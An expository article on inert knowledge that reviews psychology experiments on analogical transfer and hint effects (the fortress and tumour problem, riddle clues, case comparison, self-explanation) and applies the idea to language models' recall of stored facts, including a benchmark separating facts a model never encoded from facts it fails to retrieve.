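# Inert Knowledge in Language Models and Training for Spontaneous Application

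## What inert knowledge is and how a hint reveals it

Inert knowledge is knowledge that a learner can produce on request but does not use in a task that calls for it. For example, someone who knows the Pythagorean theorem, which gives the length of any side of a right triangle from the other two, might still work out how long to cut a bookcase board by repeatedly holding it up and trimming it. LibreTexts' *Inert Knowledge*, a page of an open textbook on critical reasoning, reports two such cases, one involving a bookcase and the other a doghouse. Both builders remembered the theorem as soon as somebody mentioned it, but it had not occurred to them that it applied to what they were building.

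The term comes from the philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead. In an essay in The New Republic on 17 April 1929, he warned teachers against "inert ideas", which pupils take in without ever using them, testing them or combining them with anything else. One of his examples was the quadratic equation. A disciplined class will learn to solve one from a textbook, and the traditional defence of the exercise was that it sharpens the mind for later use. Whitehead thought this badly wrong, because the mind is always active and cannot wait to be sharpened before it starts living. He wanted schools to teach a few important ideas and have children apply them at once, and he called keeping knowledge alive "the central problem of all education". Stevens traces this view to a talk that Whitehead gave to British mathematicians and mathematics educators in 1916.

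Whitehead offered no way to measure inert knowledge, and ordinary exams measure it poorly. A student taking a geometry exam knows that the answers come from the geometry course, which is a strong cue that the builder with the board does not have. To detect inert knowledge, an experimenter has to give people the same task with and without the cue and compare the results.

### The fortress and the tumour

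In *Analogical Problem Solving*, the psychologists Gick and Holyoak (1980) made that comparison using a puzzle by an earlier psychologist, Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A certain kind of ray can destroy the tumour at high intensity, but it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. At low intensity it harms neither. The puzzle is how a doctor can use the rays to destroy the tumour and spare the tissue. The solution they studied is to aim several weak rays from different directions, so that they meet at the tumour and add up there. Few people find it unaided; in one of the paper's control groups, 4 out of 50 did.

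The experimenters then wrote a story with the same structure and a very different subject. A rebel general wants to capture a king's fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, "like spokes on a wheel", but the king has mined them so that small groups can pass safely while a large force would set off the mines. The general needs his whole army to take the fortress, so he splits it into small groups and sends each down a different road, timed to arrive together.

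In the paper's fourth experiment, 27 undergraduates read the fortress story and two others in what looked like a memory test. They had three minutes to study each story and up to fifteen to write it out from memory. The experimenters had made the other two stories as unlike the tumour problem as they could. In one, two wine merchants race to deliver a barrel after a flood has destroyed the bridge on their route. In the other, identical twins cheat in a school race. The experimenters always put the fortress story between these two to make it harder to use later.

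After a break of a few minutes, everyone received the tumour problem. For twelve people, the instructions included one extra sentence saying that one of the stories they had read earlier would give them a hint. It did not identify the story or explain how it resembled the problem. The other fifteen received the same instructions without that sentence.

With the hint, 11 of 12 people produced the converging rays, compared with 3 of 15 without it. Two of those three gave only part of the solution and said they had not considered using the stories, so Gick and Holyoak thought it likely that only one of the fifteen had noticed the analogy and applied it. Twelve of the fifteen said they had not considered using the stories.

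The experiment rules out forgetting as the reason most people without the hint failed. Gick and Holyoak divided the fortress story into 43 small statements and counted how many each person had written down in the memory test. The group with the hint averaged 32.08 and the group without it averaged 33.53, a difference well within chance. All 27 participants recalled that many roads ran out from the fortress like spokes, the detail that makes the general's plan possible.

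### The hint gap

The result fits into one number, the *hint gap*: the success rate with a hint that known information is relevant, minus the success rate without the hint. For this experiment,

$$\text{hint gap} = \frac{11}{12} - \frac{3}{15} \approx 0.92 - 0.20 = 0.72.$$

A gap of zero means the hint did not help, either because people already used what they knew or because they could not use it even when prompted. A report of the gap should therefore include both success rates, since the gap is zero whether both are 0.95 or both are 0.05.

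The estimate of 0.72 is imprecise because there were so few participants. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, running from roughly 0.35 to 0.86, but well above zero. Other versions of the experiment have given smaller gaps. In their fifth experiment, Gick and Holyoak dropped the two distracting stories and gave the hint to people who had already tried the problem without it. Before the hint, 43% had found the solution, and by the end 76% had, a gain of 33 percentage points. This gain isn't fully comparable with 0.72, since these people had a second attempt as well as a hint. Pedone (2001), reviewing Gick and Holyoak's experiments of 1980 and 1983, gave typical solution rates of about 10% with no story and about 30% with a story but no hint, with roughly another 50% of participants solving the problem after the hint.

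The no-story figure matters because some people can solve the problem without any story, and their successes count towards the rate without a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that people who had read the story but received no hint did no better than people who had never read it.

### What a claim of inert knowledge has to show

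Calling a failure "inert knowledge" is a fairly strong claim, and a wrong answer alone does not support it. Four things have to hold:

1. The learner has the knowledge. Gick and Holyoak had the written recalls to show this.
2. The task needs the knowledge, or at least is very hard without it.
3. The knowledge goes unused when nothing in the task points to it.
4. A cue restores its use.

The second condition is easy to overlook. In *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy*, Novick and Holyoak (1991) used a problem about the number of plants in a garden to teach students an efficient method based on the lowest common multiple, then gave them a similar problem about a marching band. Hints made the students more likely to use the method, but not reliably more likely to get the right answer. About 60% solved the band problem overall, because slower methods also worked and the students had plenty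 of time. Students who solved it without the taught method had not failed the task, so scoring only right and wrong answers would have missed the change in method.

Whether the fourth condition is met depends on how much the hint gives away. Suppose Gick and Holyoak had told people to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different sides. Nearly everyone would have solved the problem, including people who had never heard of the fortress, and the hint gap would have been enormous without any inert knowledge to explain it. A fair hint does not help people who lack the knowledge, so the direct check is to give it to such people and see whether they improve.

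The sentence in the 1980 experiment seems fair by this standard, and an earlier experiment in the same paper gives some support for this. In that experiment, people were told to use a story, which they could reread at will. Of those given the fortress story, 76% came up with the converging rays. Only 49% did so when given a second story, in which the general divides his troops in the same way but does it to stage an impressive parade. If the instruction itself had given away the answer, the choice of story should have made little difference. But the hint in the fourth experiment also narrowed the search to three stories, so a participant could simply try each in turn. Gick and Holyoak thought this strategy impractical in ordinary life, where almost anything in memory might turn out to be useful.

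Novick and Holyoak tested hints of different strengths. With no hint, 19% of their students applied the full method to the marching band problem. A hint that the garden problem was similar and worth using raised this to 35%. Adding an explanation of which ideas in the two problems corresponded gave 37%, and listing which numbers corresponded gave 50%. The hint gap for the same knowledge and the same task was therefore 0.16, 0.18 or 0.31 depending on the hint, so a reported gap means little without the hint's wording.

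These students also had a difficulty that hints did not fix. In a pilot study, the researchers went back to eleven people who had never managed to use the method, even after hints, and asked them to recall it. Nine could recall the method and knew that it applied, but still could not adapt it to the new numbers.

### Knowledge in the weights and information in the prompt

The same design works on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model takes in text and continues it one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its *weights*, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's predictions. The first and longest stage of training uses an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on new text or tasks, which changes the weights again. The *prompt* is the text a user or developer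 gives the model when using it, and it doesn't change the weights. Many recent models also generate text in which they reason before giving a final answer, called *thinking* or chain of thought. This text affects the model's later output just as the prompt does, so writing out a fact while thinking gives the model another way to use it.

A model can have information in its weights, called *parametric knowledge*, or in its prompt, called *contextual knowledge*. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) describes how her group asked models about facts that never change, facts that change with time and facts that people dispute, and supplied passages that contradicted what the models had learned. The passages swayed the models more easily on the facts that never change, even though a model should be more willing to accept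 updates to changeable facts. Putting information in the prompt therefore does not guarantee that a model will use it, or use it sensibly.

How a fact enters the model can matter even more. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of invented celebrities, each with the name before the description. They then tested whether the model could go from description to name by checking which of four names it rated most likely. The model was nearly always right when all the descriptions were in the prompt, but almost never right after simple fine-tuning on the same descriptions. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it kept preferring names it had learned to produce in training. Saying that a model "was taught" a fact is therefore ambiguous unless it's clear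 whether the fact was in the prompt or in the fine-tuning data.

In the prompt result, however, Lampinen and colleagues instructed the model to use the supplied documents when answering, and that instruction acts as a hint. The high score therefore shows how well the model uses information it has been directed to, not how well it does at *spontaneous application*, the use of relevant knowledge when nothing in the task indicates that it is relevant. Researchers have also run the hint experiment on language models. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's GPT-3 missed the fortress analogy among distracting stories until it received the original hint. GPT-3 had the stories in its prompt the whole time, whereas the undergraduates of 1980 were working from memory. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) compares GPT-4 with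 people, both with and without the hint.

### Four points of failure

At least four things can go wrong between learning something and using it, and the builder with the bookcase can illustrate all of them. The first is *recall*. The builder may have met the theorem but be unable to produce it, or may produce it only when the question is worded as it was in the old textbook. The second is *combination*. The builder can state the theorem and the bookcase's height and width, but cannot put them together to get the diagonal. The third is *noticing*, which failed in the LibreTexts story and the fortress experiment. The person could recall and combine the knowledge, but it never came to mind. The fourth is *acting*. The builder thinks of the theorem, perhaps even says so aloud, but goes on trimming the board by eye.

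A hint helps most directly with noticing. It does little for a builder who cannot remember the theorem or do the calculation, so a small hint gap, with low success both with and without the hint, suggests that one of these is the problem. Failures of acting are harder to separate from failures of noticing, because both lead to the same badly cut board. A language model's thinking sometimes shows which failure occurred. If the relevant fact appears there but the final answer doesn't use it, the model noticed the fact and failed to act on it.

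## Why people fail to use what they know, and what teaching helps

Psychologists disagree about why knowledge goes unused. In *Inert Knowledge: Analyses and Remedies*, Renkl, Mandl and Gruber (1996) sorted the explanations into three groups. The problem may be how people control their own thinking, the form in which they hold the knowledge, or the situation in which they learned it.

### Three explanations

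According to a *metaprocess* explanation, people have the knowledge in usable form but don't try to recall it. For example, a student may start calculating as soon as she sees a physics problem, without asking whether she has met a similar one before. If this is why she fails, a general reminder to stop and think about what she already knows should be enough. It should also help with everything she knows, because it corrects her failure to search her memory rather than any particular piece of knowledge.

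On a *structure deficit* explanation, people hold the knowledge in a form that is hard to use. Stark and colleagues (2004), in *Overcoming Problems of Knowledge Application and Transfer*, describe learners who memorise formulae and choose between them by superficial features of the task. When those features change, the learners do badly, even though the underlying task is the same. If this explanation is right, how people first learn a fact should affect how often they use it later, even if they can recall it equally well. A reminder should help people less if their knowledge is in the wrong form. The students in Novick and Holyoak's pilot study who couldn't adapt the method to new numbers fit this description.

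*Situatedness* explanations go further. In *Träges Wissen* (1996), a German article on the same three families, Renkl describes them as challenging the usual concepts of knowledge and transfer by tying knowledge to the context in which it was learned. In the standard example, Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann's *Mathematics in the Streets and in the Schools* (1985), researchers posed as customers of five young street vendors in Brazil. The children worked out 98% of the prices correctly, but only 37% of similar sums given as bare arithmetic. On this view, people should use their knowledge less when the setting changes, even if the task and their knowledge stay the same, and use should recover when the new setting resembles the old one. Renkl points out in his lecture slides, *Vorlesung Pädagogische Psychologie*, that this view makes it puzzling how people ever transfer anything.

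The hint gap alone doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. A hint might fix a poor search, make up for a poorly stored fact by telling the person where in memory to look, or recreate part of the original situation. To separate the explanations, an experimenter has to vary the form of learning or the setting while keeping the hint the same.

### Clues to riddles

The fortress and the tumour have little in common on the surface, so people might miss the connection simply because it is hard to see. Perfetto, Bransford and Franks (1983), in *Constraints on access in a problem solving context*, used clues that almost gave away the answers. In one riddle, a man has married twenty women in his town. All are alive, he has divorced none of them, and he has broken no law. Before seeing the riddle, some students read the sentence "A minister marries several people each week."

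Students who knew that the sentences would help did very well on the riddles. Students who had read the same sentences without knowing this did no better than students who had never seen them. The result surprised the researchers, who had expected the clues to work without any prompting. They also concluded that the clues had never come to these students' minds, rather than being considered and rejected.

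The Vanderbilt group then changed the form of the clues. In *Memory access*, Adams, Kasserman and colleagues (1988) had 63 undergraduates listen to ten clues and rate how generally true each one was. Some students heard plain facts, while others heard the same information as small puzzles followed by their solutions, such as "You can marry several people each week; if you are a minister." Four minutes later, in what looked like a separate experiment, everyone had 40 seconds to solve each of five riddles. Students who had heard plain facts solved 36% of the riddles. Those who had heard the puzzle form solved 56% if the speaker paused before the solution and 51% if not.

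The experimenters then revealed the connection, presented all ten riddles, and asked the students to recall the matching clues. On the five new riddles, the plain-fact group recalled the clue 62% of the time and the two puzzle groups 75% and 72%. The hint gap was therefore roughly 26 percentage points for plain facts and 20 for puzzles, though the comparison is inexact because the first test asked for solutions and the second for clues. Still, the puzzle form raised unprompted use, but a hint continued to help considerably.

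The students did worse on the five riddles they had already attempted. The plain-fact group solved 48% of these, against 62% of the new ones. Adams and colleagues think that remembering their own wrong answers interfered with the students' thinking. A hint may therefore help less after a failed attempt than at the start, so experiments that give the hint only after a first attempt can underestimate the hint gap.

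Their second experiment is more useful for choosing between explanations. If the puzzle sentences had just put students in a problem-solving mood, or made them suspect a connection between the two tasks, the benefit should have spread to any plain facts heard in the same session. The researchers played mixed lists of five puzzle sentences and five plain facts to some of 73 new students. Students solved 49% of the riddles that matched the puzzle sentences. Two other groups with mixed lists solved 29% and 33% of the riddles that matched the plain facts, no better than the 35% solved by students who had heard only plain facts. Once the students knew about the connection, they recalled the two kinds of clue about equally well, at 77% each on new riddles.

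So the form of a sentence affected whether students used it unprompted, but had little effect on whether they could produce it on request. This is the pattern expected from a structure deficit, not from a general failure of self-control. Adams and colleagues connect the result to Herbert Simon's theory that competent people store knowledge as condition-action pairs. Someone may know how to compute the mean, median and mode without knowing when to use each. A puzzle sentence supplies the missing condition because it begins with a situation that needs explaining.

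A larger experiment weakens the case somewhat. Adams (1992), in *Encoding and Retrieval Processes*, gave 420 students ten riddles each and varied the time allowed per riddle. The figures below are the average number of riddles solved by students who received no hint.

| Clues heard beforehand | 40 seconds | 80 seconds | 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Plain facts | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
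| Puzzle form | 4.2 | 5.1 | 5.5 |

Plain facts helped at every time limit, contrary to the 1983 result. The puzzle form had a reliable advantage over plain facts only at 80 and 120 seconds, not at the 40 seconds used in 1988. When students heard a mixture of both forms, their solution rate was only 5 to 8 percentage points higher for riddles with puzzle clues than for riddles with plain facts. Adams still took the mixed-list results as evidence that people store the two forms differently. The form of a fact probably matters, but less than the 1988 experiments suggested.

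Researchers also disagree about what extra time does. Bowden (1985) allowed two minutes per riddle and found that students without a hint did as well as students with one. He concluded that the earlier failures came from an unnatural time limit. Ross, Ryan and Tenpenny (1989) changed the order of the riddles and the effect disappeared. According to Adams, they explained that Bowden's students met easy riddles first, solved one or two by themselves, and recognised their answers from the list of clues. The students then knew that the list was worth searching, so the experiment had in effect given them the hint. This can happen in any test that contains several items of the same kind.

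### Comparing examples

Another remedy is to teach the same idea through more than one example. In 1983 Gick and Holyoak paired the fortress story with one in which a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw their buckets of water at once. Participants read both stories and wrote down how they were alike. This was meant to help them form a *schema*, a general description of the problem and its solution without details such as armies or fires. People who read two stories solved the tumour problem more often than people who read one, both before and after a hint. Those who wrote better descriptions of the similarity did best. When people read only one story, adding a statement or diagram of the principle rarely led them to use it unprompted.

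In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) tested whether comparing two stories helps students or whether reading a second story is enough. In their first experiment, two groups of 19 students read both stories, but only one group wrote a comparison. Before a hint, 47% of the students who compared the stories found the converging-rays solution to the tumour problem, against 16% of those who didn't. After the hint, the totals were 68% and 74%, so the hint added 21 percentage points with comparison and 58 without it. Because both groups could use the solution about equally well after the hint, comparison seems to have helped students notice that it applied. This is unusually direct evidence for a teaching method, but the groups were small and the students got the tumour problem immediately after the stories.

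The advantage did not hold when the setting changed. In the second experiment, students spent half an hour on a questionnaire for an unrelated study before they saw the tumour problem. Of those who had compared the stories, 11% solved it unprompted, against 10% of those who hadn't. Spencer and Weisberg (1986) had found much the same with a delay of only six minutes. When an instructor in their study, rather than the original experimenter, presented the tumour problem as a class demonstration, hardly anyone used the stories without a hint, however good their comparisons had been.

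Catrambone and Holyoak ran three more experiments to try to restore the effect. The table covers students who compared examples and then had a delay. In the fourth experiment, some students waited half an hour and others had no delay, but this made no difference to the results.

| Experiment and training | Delay | Solved without a hint | Solved in total, after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: two stories, open comparison | 30 minutes | 11% | 71% |
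| 2: the same | 1 week | 7% | 47% |
| 3: the same, tumour problem reworded | 30 minutes | 20% | 65% |
| 3: the same | 1 week | 23% | 62% |
| 4: detailed questions, third example, reworded problem | none or 30 minutes | 53% | 82% |
| 5: the same kind of training, including a third example | 1 week | 74% | 91% |

The detailed questions changed what students wrote. When asked only how two stories were alike, many students mentioned themes such as a hero who saves the day. Questions about the goal, the obstacle and the method directed them to what the stories share with the tumour problem. The third example was about an aquarium, and it made no reliable difference whether students solved it themselves or read it as a story.

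The 74% after a week is impressive, but it comes from 23 students and was partly due to the new wording of the tumour problem. The original version mentioned a large dose of rays. The revised one stated that the rays would destroy the tumour if they reached it "all at once" at high intensity. Unpublished follow-up work traced the benefit to that phrase, which is close to a small hint inside the task. Needham and Begg (1991), in *Problem-oriented training promotes spontaneous analogical transfer*, raised a different worry, that students who spend about an hour on a series of similar problems may come to expect another. That is a reasonable objection to the same-day experiments, but a weaker one when a week and an unrelated task come in between.

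Comparison has also worked outside laboratory puzzles. Thompson, Gentner and Loewenstein (2000), in *Avoiding Missed Opportunities in Managerial Life*, gave management students two cases that illustrated the same negotiating principle. Some students advised the main character in each case, while others compared the cases to find what they had in common. In a later face-to-face negotiation, the students who had compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the principle. None of the advice-givers drew a parallel between the cases, although both appeared on the same page. The same researchers had reported the benefit a year earlier in *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation*. This is stronger evidence than an exam would give because it measures behaviour in a live task. But someone who has just studied negotiation cases has good reason to think of them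 when a negotiation begins.

Comparing examples may help people retrieve knowledge they already have in memory. In *Reviving Inert Knowledge* (2009), Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues found that people who compared two examples became better at recalling older cases with the same structure, including cases from their own experience. This suggests that a structure deficit could be partly repaired at the moment of use by giving the person a better description to search memory with.

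Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013) pooled 57 experiments in *Learning Through Case Comparisons* and found that comparing cases had an average benefit of half a standard deviation. The benefit was larger when people were tested immediately, which fits the trouble Catrambone and Holyoak had with delays. But the average covers many kinds of test, including direct questions about the material, so it isn't an estimate of how much comparison increases spontaneous application.

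### Explaining a solution, or trying before being told

Interest in self-explanation began with a small observational study. In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) recorded students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics, then compared the four who did best on later problems with the four who did worst. The better students solved 82% of the problems and the weaker ones 46%. While studying, the better students had explained far more of the steps to themselves and had more often noticed that they did not understand something. Renkl (1999), in *Learning mathematics from worked-out examples*, reports that worked examples do little for learners who don't process them actively.

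Able students may simply explain more, so the observation doesn't show that explaining helps. To test this, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) prompted students to explain. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, 14 eighth-graders explained each sentence of a text about the circulatory system, while 10 others read the text twice. Scores rose by 32 percentage points among those who explained and 22 among those who read it twice. Bisra, Liu and colleagues (2018) later pooled 69 comparisons in *Inducing Self-Explanation* and found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations. These results suggest that prompting explanation improves understanding. But the eighth-graders knew the questions were about the circulatory system, so the test couldn't show whether they would notice on their own when to use what they had learned.

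Needham and Begg tested whether students would apply what they had learned without being prompted. Sixty students read five stories, each with a dilemma and its solution. Half tried to explain why the solution was correct, and half studied the story to remember it. After each story, the experimenter explained the solution to everyone. The students then faced five new problems with the same underlying solutions, but no one told them about the connection. Those who had tried to explain the solutions solved 90% of the new problems, compared with 69% for those who had memorised the stories. In a pilot test without any training, no more than 10% of students solved any given problem.

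The participants' explanations were nearly always wrong. The benefit seems to have come from attempting an explanation and then hearing the right one, and it shrank a great deal when the experimenter repeated the story instead of explaining it. The memorisers recalled the stories better in a test but used them less, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that inert knowledge is just weakly learned.

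The difference between the explainers and the memorisers probably didn't come from catching on during the test. On the first new problem, 26 of the 30 explainers and 21 of the 30 memorisers succeeded, and the success rates barely changed afterwards. Still, the memorisers' 69% is a high rate for people who had only memorised. Seeing five stories directly before five problems may have been enough of a cue for many of them, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to how people would do on another day in another room.

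John Bransford, who worked on the riddle experiments, took the idea of starting with a problem into schools. With colleagues at Vanderbilt he developed *anchored instruction*, in which students spend a long time on one realistic problem and learn the mathematics as they need it. Their best-known materials were video stories about Jasper Woodbury. In one, Jasper buys a boat and must decide whether he can get it home before dark without running out of fuel. The necessary figures are scattered through the story, so students first have to work out what to ask. In a trial across nine US states, Jasper classes did better than matched classes at word problems and at planning solutions, and about equally well on basic mathematical concepts. The trial compared whole classes, so differences between teachers may account for some of the gain.

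Schwartz and Bransford (1998) ran a tighter test of the order of teaching in *A Time for Telling*. Some university students looked for patterns in data from classic memory experiments and then heard a lecture on the theory. Others summarised a text on the same experiments before the same lecture, and a third group worked through the data twice without a lecture. A week later, all of them predicted the results of a new experiment. The students who had worked on the data and then heard the lecture did much better than the other two groups. However, those who had summarised the text did just as well on a true-or-false test of the concepts, so an ordinary exam would not have shown the difference.

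In *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, Sinha and Kapur (2021) pooled 53 studies in which students tried problems before instruction. On tests of conceptual understanding and transfer, this order had an average advantage of 0.36 standard deviations over teaching first. The effect is real but fairly modest, and in most of the tests students were again told which topic was being tested.

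Seeing a solution can also help when someone is still stuck on the problem. In *Spontaneous Access and Analogical Incubation Effects*, Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave 40 students eight puzzles and interrupted them with other puzzles to rate for difficulty, each with its answer on the back. Some of these had the same underlying solution as a puzzle the student had failed to solve. The researchers filmed the sessions to see when students returned to earlier puzzles. Even students who were unaware of the connection returned to the matching puzzle right after such an interruption more often than expected from their behaviour after unrelated puzzles, and they then did better on it. An unsolved problem seems to make people more alert to its solution, though Gick and Holyoak (1980) had found no advantage in presenting the problem first.

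### Situated learning and its critics

Spencer and Weisberg's result and the case of the Brazilian vendors could both mean that people can use what they learn only where they learned it. The anthropologist Jean Lave came close to this position. In *Cognition in Practice* (1988), she described shoppers who got 98% of their calculations right when comparing prices in a supermarket but averaged 59% on a written arithmetic test. Lave argued that arithmetic in the shop and arithmetic at school are different activities, with different purposes and tools. If she is right, it is a mistake to look for one mental skill that moves from the classroom to the shop, much of the research on transfer addresses the wrong question, and people should learn by taking part in real practices, as apprentices do.

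Anderson, Reder and Simon (1996) replied in *Situated Learning and Education* to four claims from the situated learning literature: that action depends on the concrete situation, that knowledge does not transfer between tasks, that abstract teaching is of little use, and that teaching has to take place in complex social settings. They considered each claim partly true but badly overstated. Some learning does stay tied to its context, but people use reading and arithmetic in many places outside school. A failure to transfer in one experiment does not show that transfer can't occur. Against the claim about abstract teaching, they cited a study in which about twenty minutes of abstract instruction brought novices up to the level of experts at telling the sex of day-old chicks, a skill that normally takes years of practice.

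James Greeno, replying for the situated side in *On Claims That Answer the Wrong Questions* (1997), objected that Anderson and his colleagues had attacked claims that situated theorists did not hold. He argued that transfer happens when a new activity offers the same opportunities for action as the old one and the person has learned to recognise them. This position is more defensible, but it makes much the same predictions as the view that people need to store the right conditions with their knowledge. By 2000 Anderson, Greeno, Reder and Simon had published a joint article on where they agreed.

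An experiment in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) does not fit the strong version of the claim. The 21 students had learned about the tumour problem from a psychology textbook and in class. Three to seven days later, they came to a laboratory, where no one mentioned the course, and read about an expensive lightbulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could repair the filament but would shatter the glass, while a weak one would do neither. Of these students, 81% suggested using several weak lasers from different directions, compared with 10% of students whose textbooks didn't cover the tumour problem. Three of the four who failed couldn't solve the tumour problem either, so they had probably never learned the solution.

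The place, the people and the purpose had all changed, yet nearly everyone who knew the solution used it. The result presumably differed from Spencer and Weisberg's because lasers resemble X-rays much more than soldiers do. A changed setting takes away one set of reminders, but a similar subject can replace them, so the setting seems to be only one cue among several.

### How far transfer reaches, and how to test it

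Results like these are hard to compare because "far" transfer can mean several things. *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) proposes describing each experiment on nine dimensions. Six concern the context: the field of knowledge, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose, whether people work alone or together, and the form of the task, such as writing or speaking. The other three concern what people have to transfer, how the experimenter measures it, and how much people have to remember for themselves. In these terms, the lightbulb experiment is far in time and place but near in subject, while the fortress experiment is far in subject but has a gap of only a few minutes in the same room.

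Memory demands are the dimension that matters most for inert knowledge. A person may only have to carry out a procedure chosen for them, may also have to recognise that it fits, or may have to think of it without prompting. Barnett and Ceci argued that much of the century-long dispute over whether transfer happens came from comparing experiments that differed in such ways, and few studies had tested transfer that was far on many dimensions at once.

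*Rethinking Transfer* (Bransford and Schwartz, 1999) makes the more basic criticism that nearly all the tests cut people off from books, colleagues and second attempts, and measure how many solve the problem straight away. It calls this "sequestered problem solving". Outside the laboratory people look things up, ask questions and revise, so the paper proposes measuring *preparation for future learning*, meaning how well earlier learning helps someone learn what a new problem requires. In one example, fifth-graders and college students both produced poor plans to protect bald eagles. The plans alone would suggest that the extra years of schooling had achieved nothing, but when asked what they would want to find out, the children mostly asked about the eagles themselves and the college students asked about the habitats and ecosystems that eagles depend on.

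*Inventing to Prepare for Future Learning* (Schwartz and Martin, 2004) tested the proposal with ninth-graders, who either tried to invent their own way to compare scores from different scales or learned and practised a standard procedure. A later test included a problem that required a related method. For some students in each group, the test also included a worked example of that method. The example helped the students who had tried to invent a method but did little for those who had practised the procedure. Without the example, the two kinds of teaching would have looked equally effective.

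This is a fair criticism of tests that count only immediate solutions, but it applies less when people fail to notice that their knowledge is relevant. The ninth-graders had to work through the example as part of the test. A builder who is trimming a board by eye and doesn't suspect that geometry would help has no reason to look it up.

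## Facts that are stored but not recalled

The students in Gick and Holyoak's experiment could write out most of the fortress story, so forgetting did not explain their failure. A language model that answers a factual question wrongly, by contrast, may never have learned the fact, or may have it stored in its weights and fail to produce it. An ordinary quiz can't distinguish these two errors, although their remedies differ. Learning a missing fact requires more training text or a larger model, but if the fact is already stored, the model needs a better way to retrieve it.

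### Missing or out of reach

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate the two cases by asking about the same fact with different amounts of help. One of their examples is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. To test whether a model has stored a fact, they give it the Wikipedia passage that states the fact, cut off just before the answer, and have the model continue. A second version keeps the passage but replaces its last sentence with a question. Models have very probably trained on Wikipedia, so both tasks recreate the context in which the fact appeared in training. The researchers turn thinking off so that the model can't infer the answer from other information.

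A harder test uses four questions without the passage. Two give the band and ask for the club, and two give the club and ask for the band. Each pair has one question worded much like Wikipedia and one worded more conversationally. The model answers every question eight times, and its grade on a question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q},$$

where $c_q$ and $i_q$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, leaving out the few that are too vague to judge. The model has *encoded* the fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ on at least one of the two passage tasks. It *knows* the fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ on all four questions.

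These definitions give five possible profiles for the Boardwalk fact. A model that can neither complete the passage nor answer the questions has an encoding failure. A model that completes the passage and answers all four questions without thinking has direct recall. Another model might complete the passage but be unable to say, without thinking, which band first played at the Boardwalk. If it answers all four questions once thinking is on, its profile is recall with thinking, and if it still fails, its profile is recall failure. The fifth profile, inference without encoding, is for a model that can't complete the passage but gets the answers by thinking. It might reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk put on new bands there.

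The researchers built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 such facts, and used it to test 13 models from Google and OpenAI. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for two leading models and for the largest and smallest models tested from Google's Gemma 3 family.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
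| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 98% and 95% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% and 34%. Thinking recovered more than half of these. Across all models trained to think, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but failed to recall without it.

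Among the Gemma models, increasing size alone from 1 billion to 27 billion weights cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%. The larger model recalled far more facts in total, but the share of facts encoded without being directly recalled also rose, from about 13% to 40%.

### Is the standard for knowing too strict?

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two items, but it counts as known only if the model passes four out of four. A model that passes each item 80% of the time, independently of the others, would be scored as encoding 96% of facts and knowing only 41%, even though it did equally well on both kinds of test. Some of the measured recall failure could therefore come from the scoring.

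GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65% of the facts it had encoded. A much more ordinary standard counts only the two questions in Wikipedia's order, such as those asking where Oasis first played, and GPT-5 met it for 82.9% of encoded facts. The failure rate thus falls from 35% to 17%, so about half of GPT-5's recall failure depends on including the reversed questions. Thinking raised the 82.9% by about 12 percentage points, leaving around 5% of encoded facts not recalled when the question follows the original order.

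Wording seems to matter less than direction. Calderon and colleagues compared the two wordings 104 times and found no reliable difference, although a model could do equally well on both overall while passing on different facts for each. When they raised the pass mark to 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly everything.

The passage might also give too much away, so that a model gets credit for storing a fact it only guessed. The researchers tried to leave out facts that a reader could guess from the passage. Gemma 3 1B saw the same passages and succeeded on only 14% of the facts, which suggests that the passages rarely help a model that lacks the knowledge. But a stronger model is a better guesser, so the 95 to 98% may still be a little high.

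### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall fails most often on obscure facts. The study compared facts from the least visited fifth of its Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled only 63.3% of the obscure ones, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

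Calderon and colleagues attribute this to how much a question differs from the text the model learned from. A popular fact appears in many documents, with different wording and surrounding details, so a new question is likely to resemble at least one of them. An obscure fact may have appeared in only one or two places, and a short question leaves out most of what surrounded it there. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, who use knowledge more readily when a new situation looks like the one in which they learned it.

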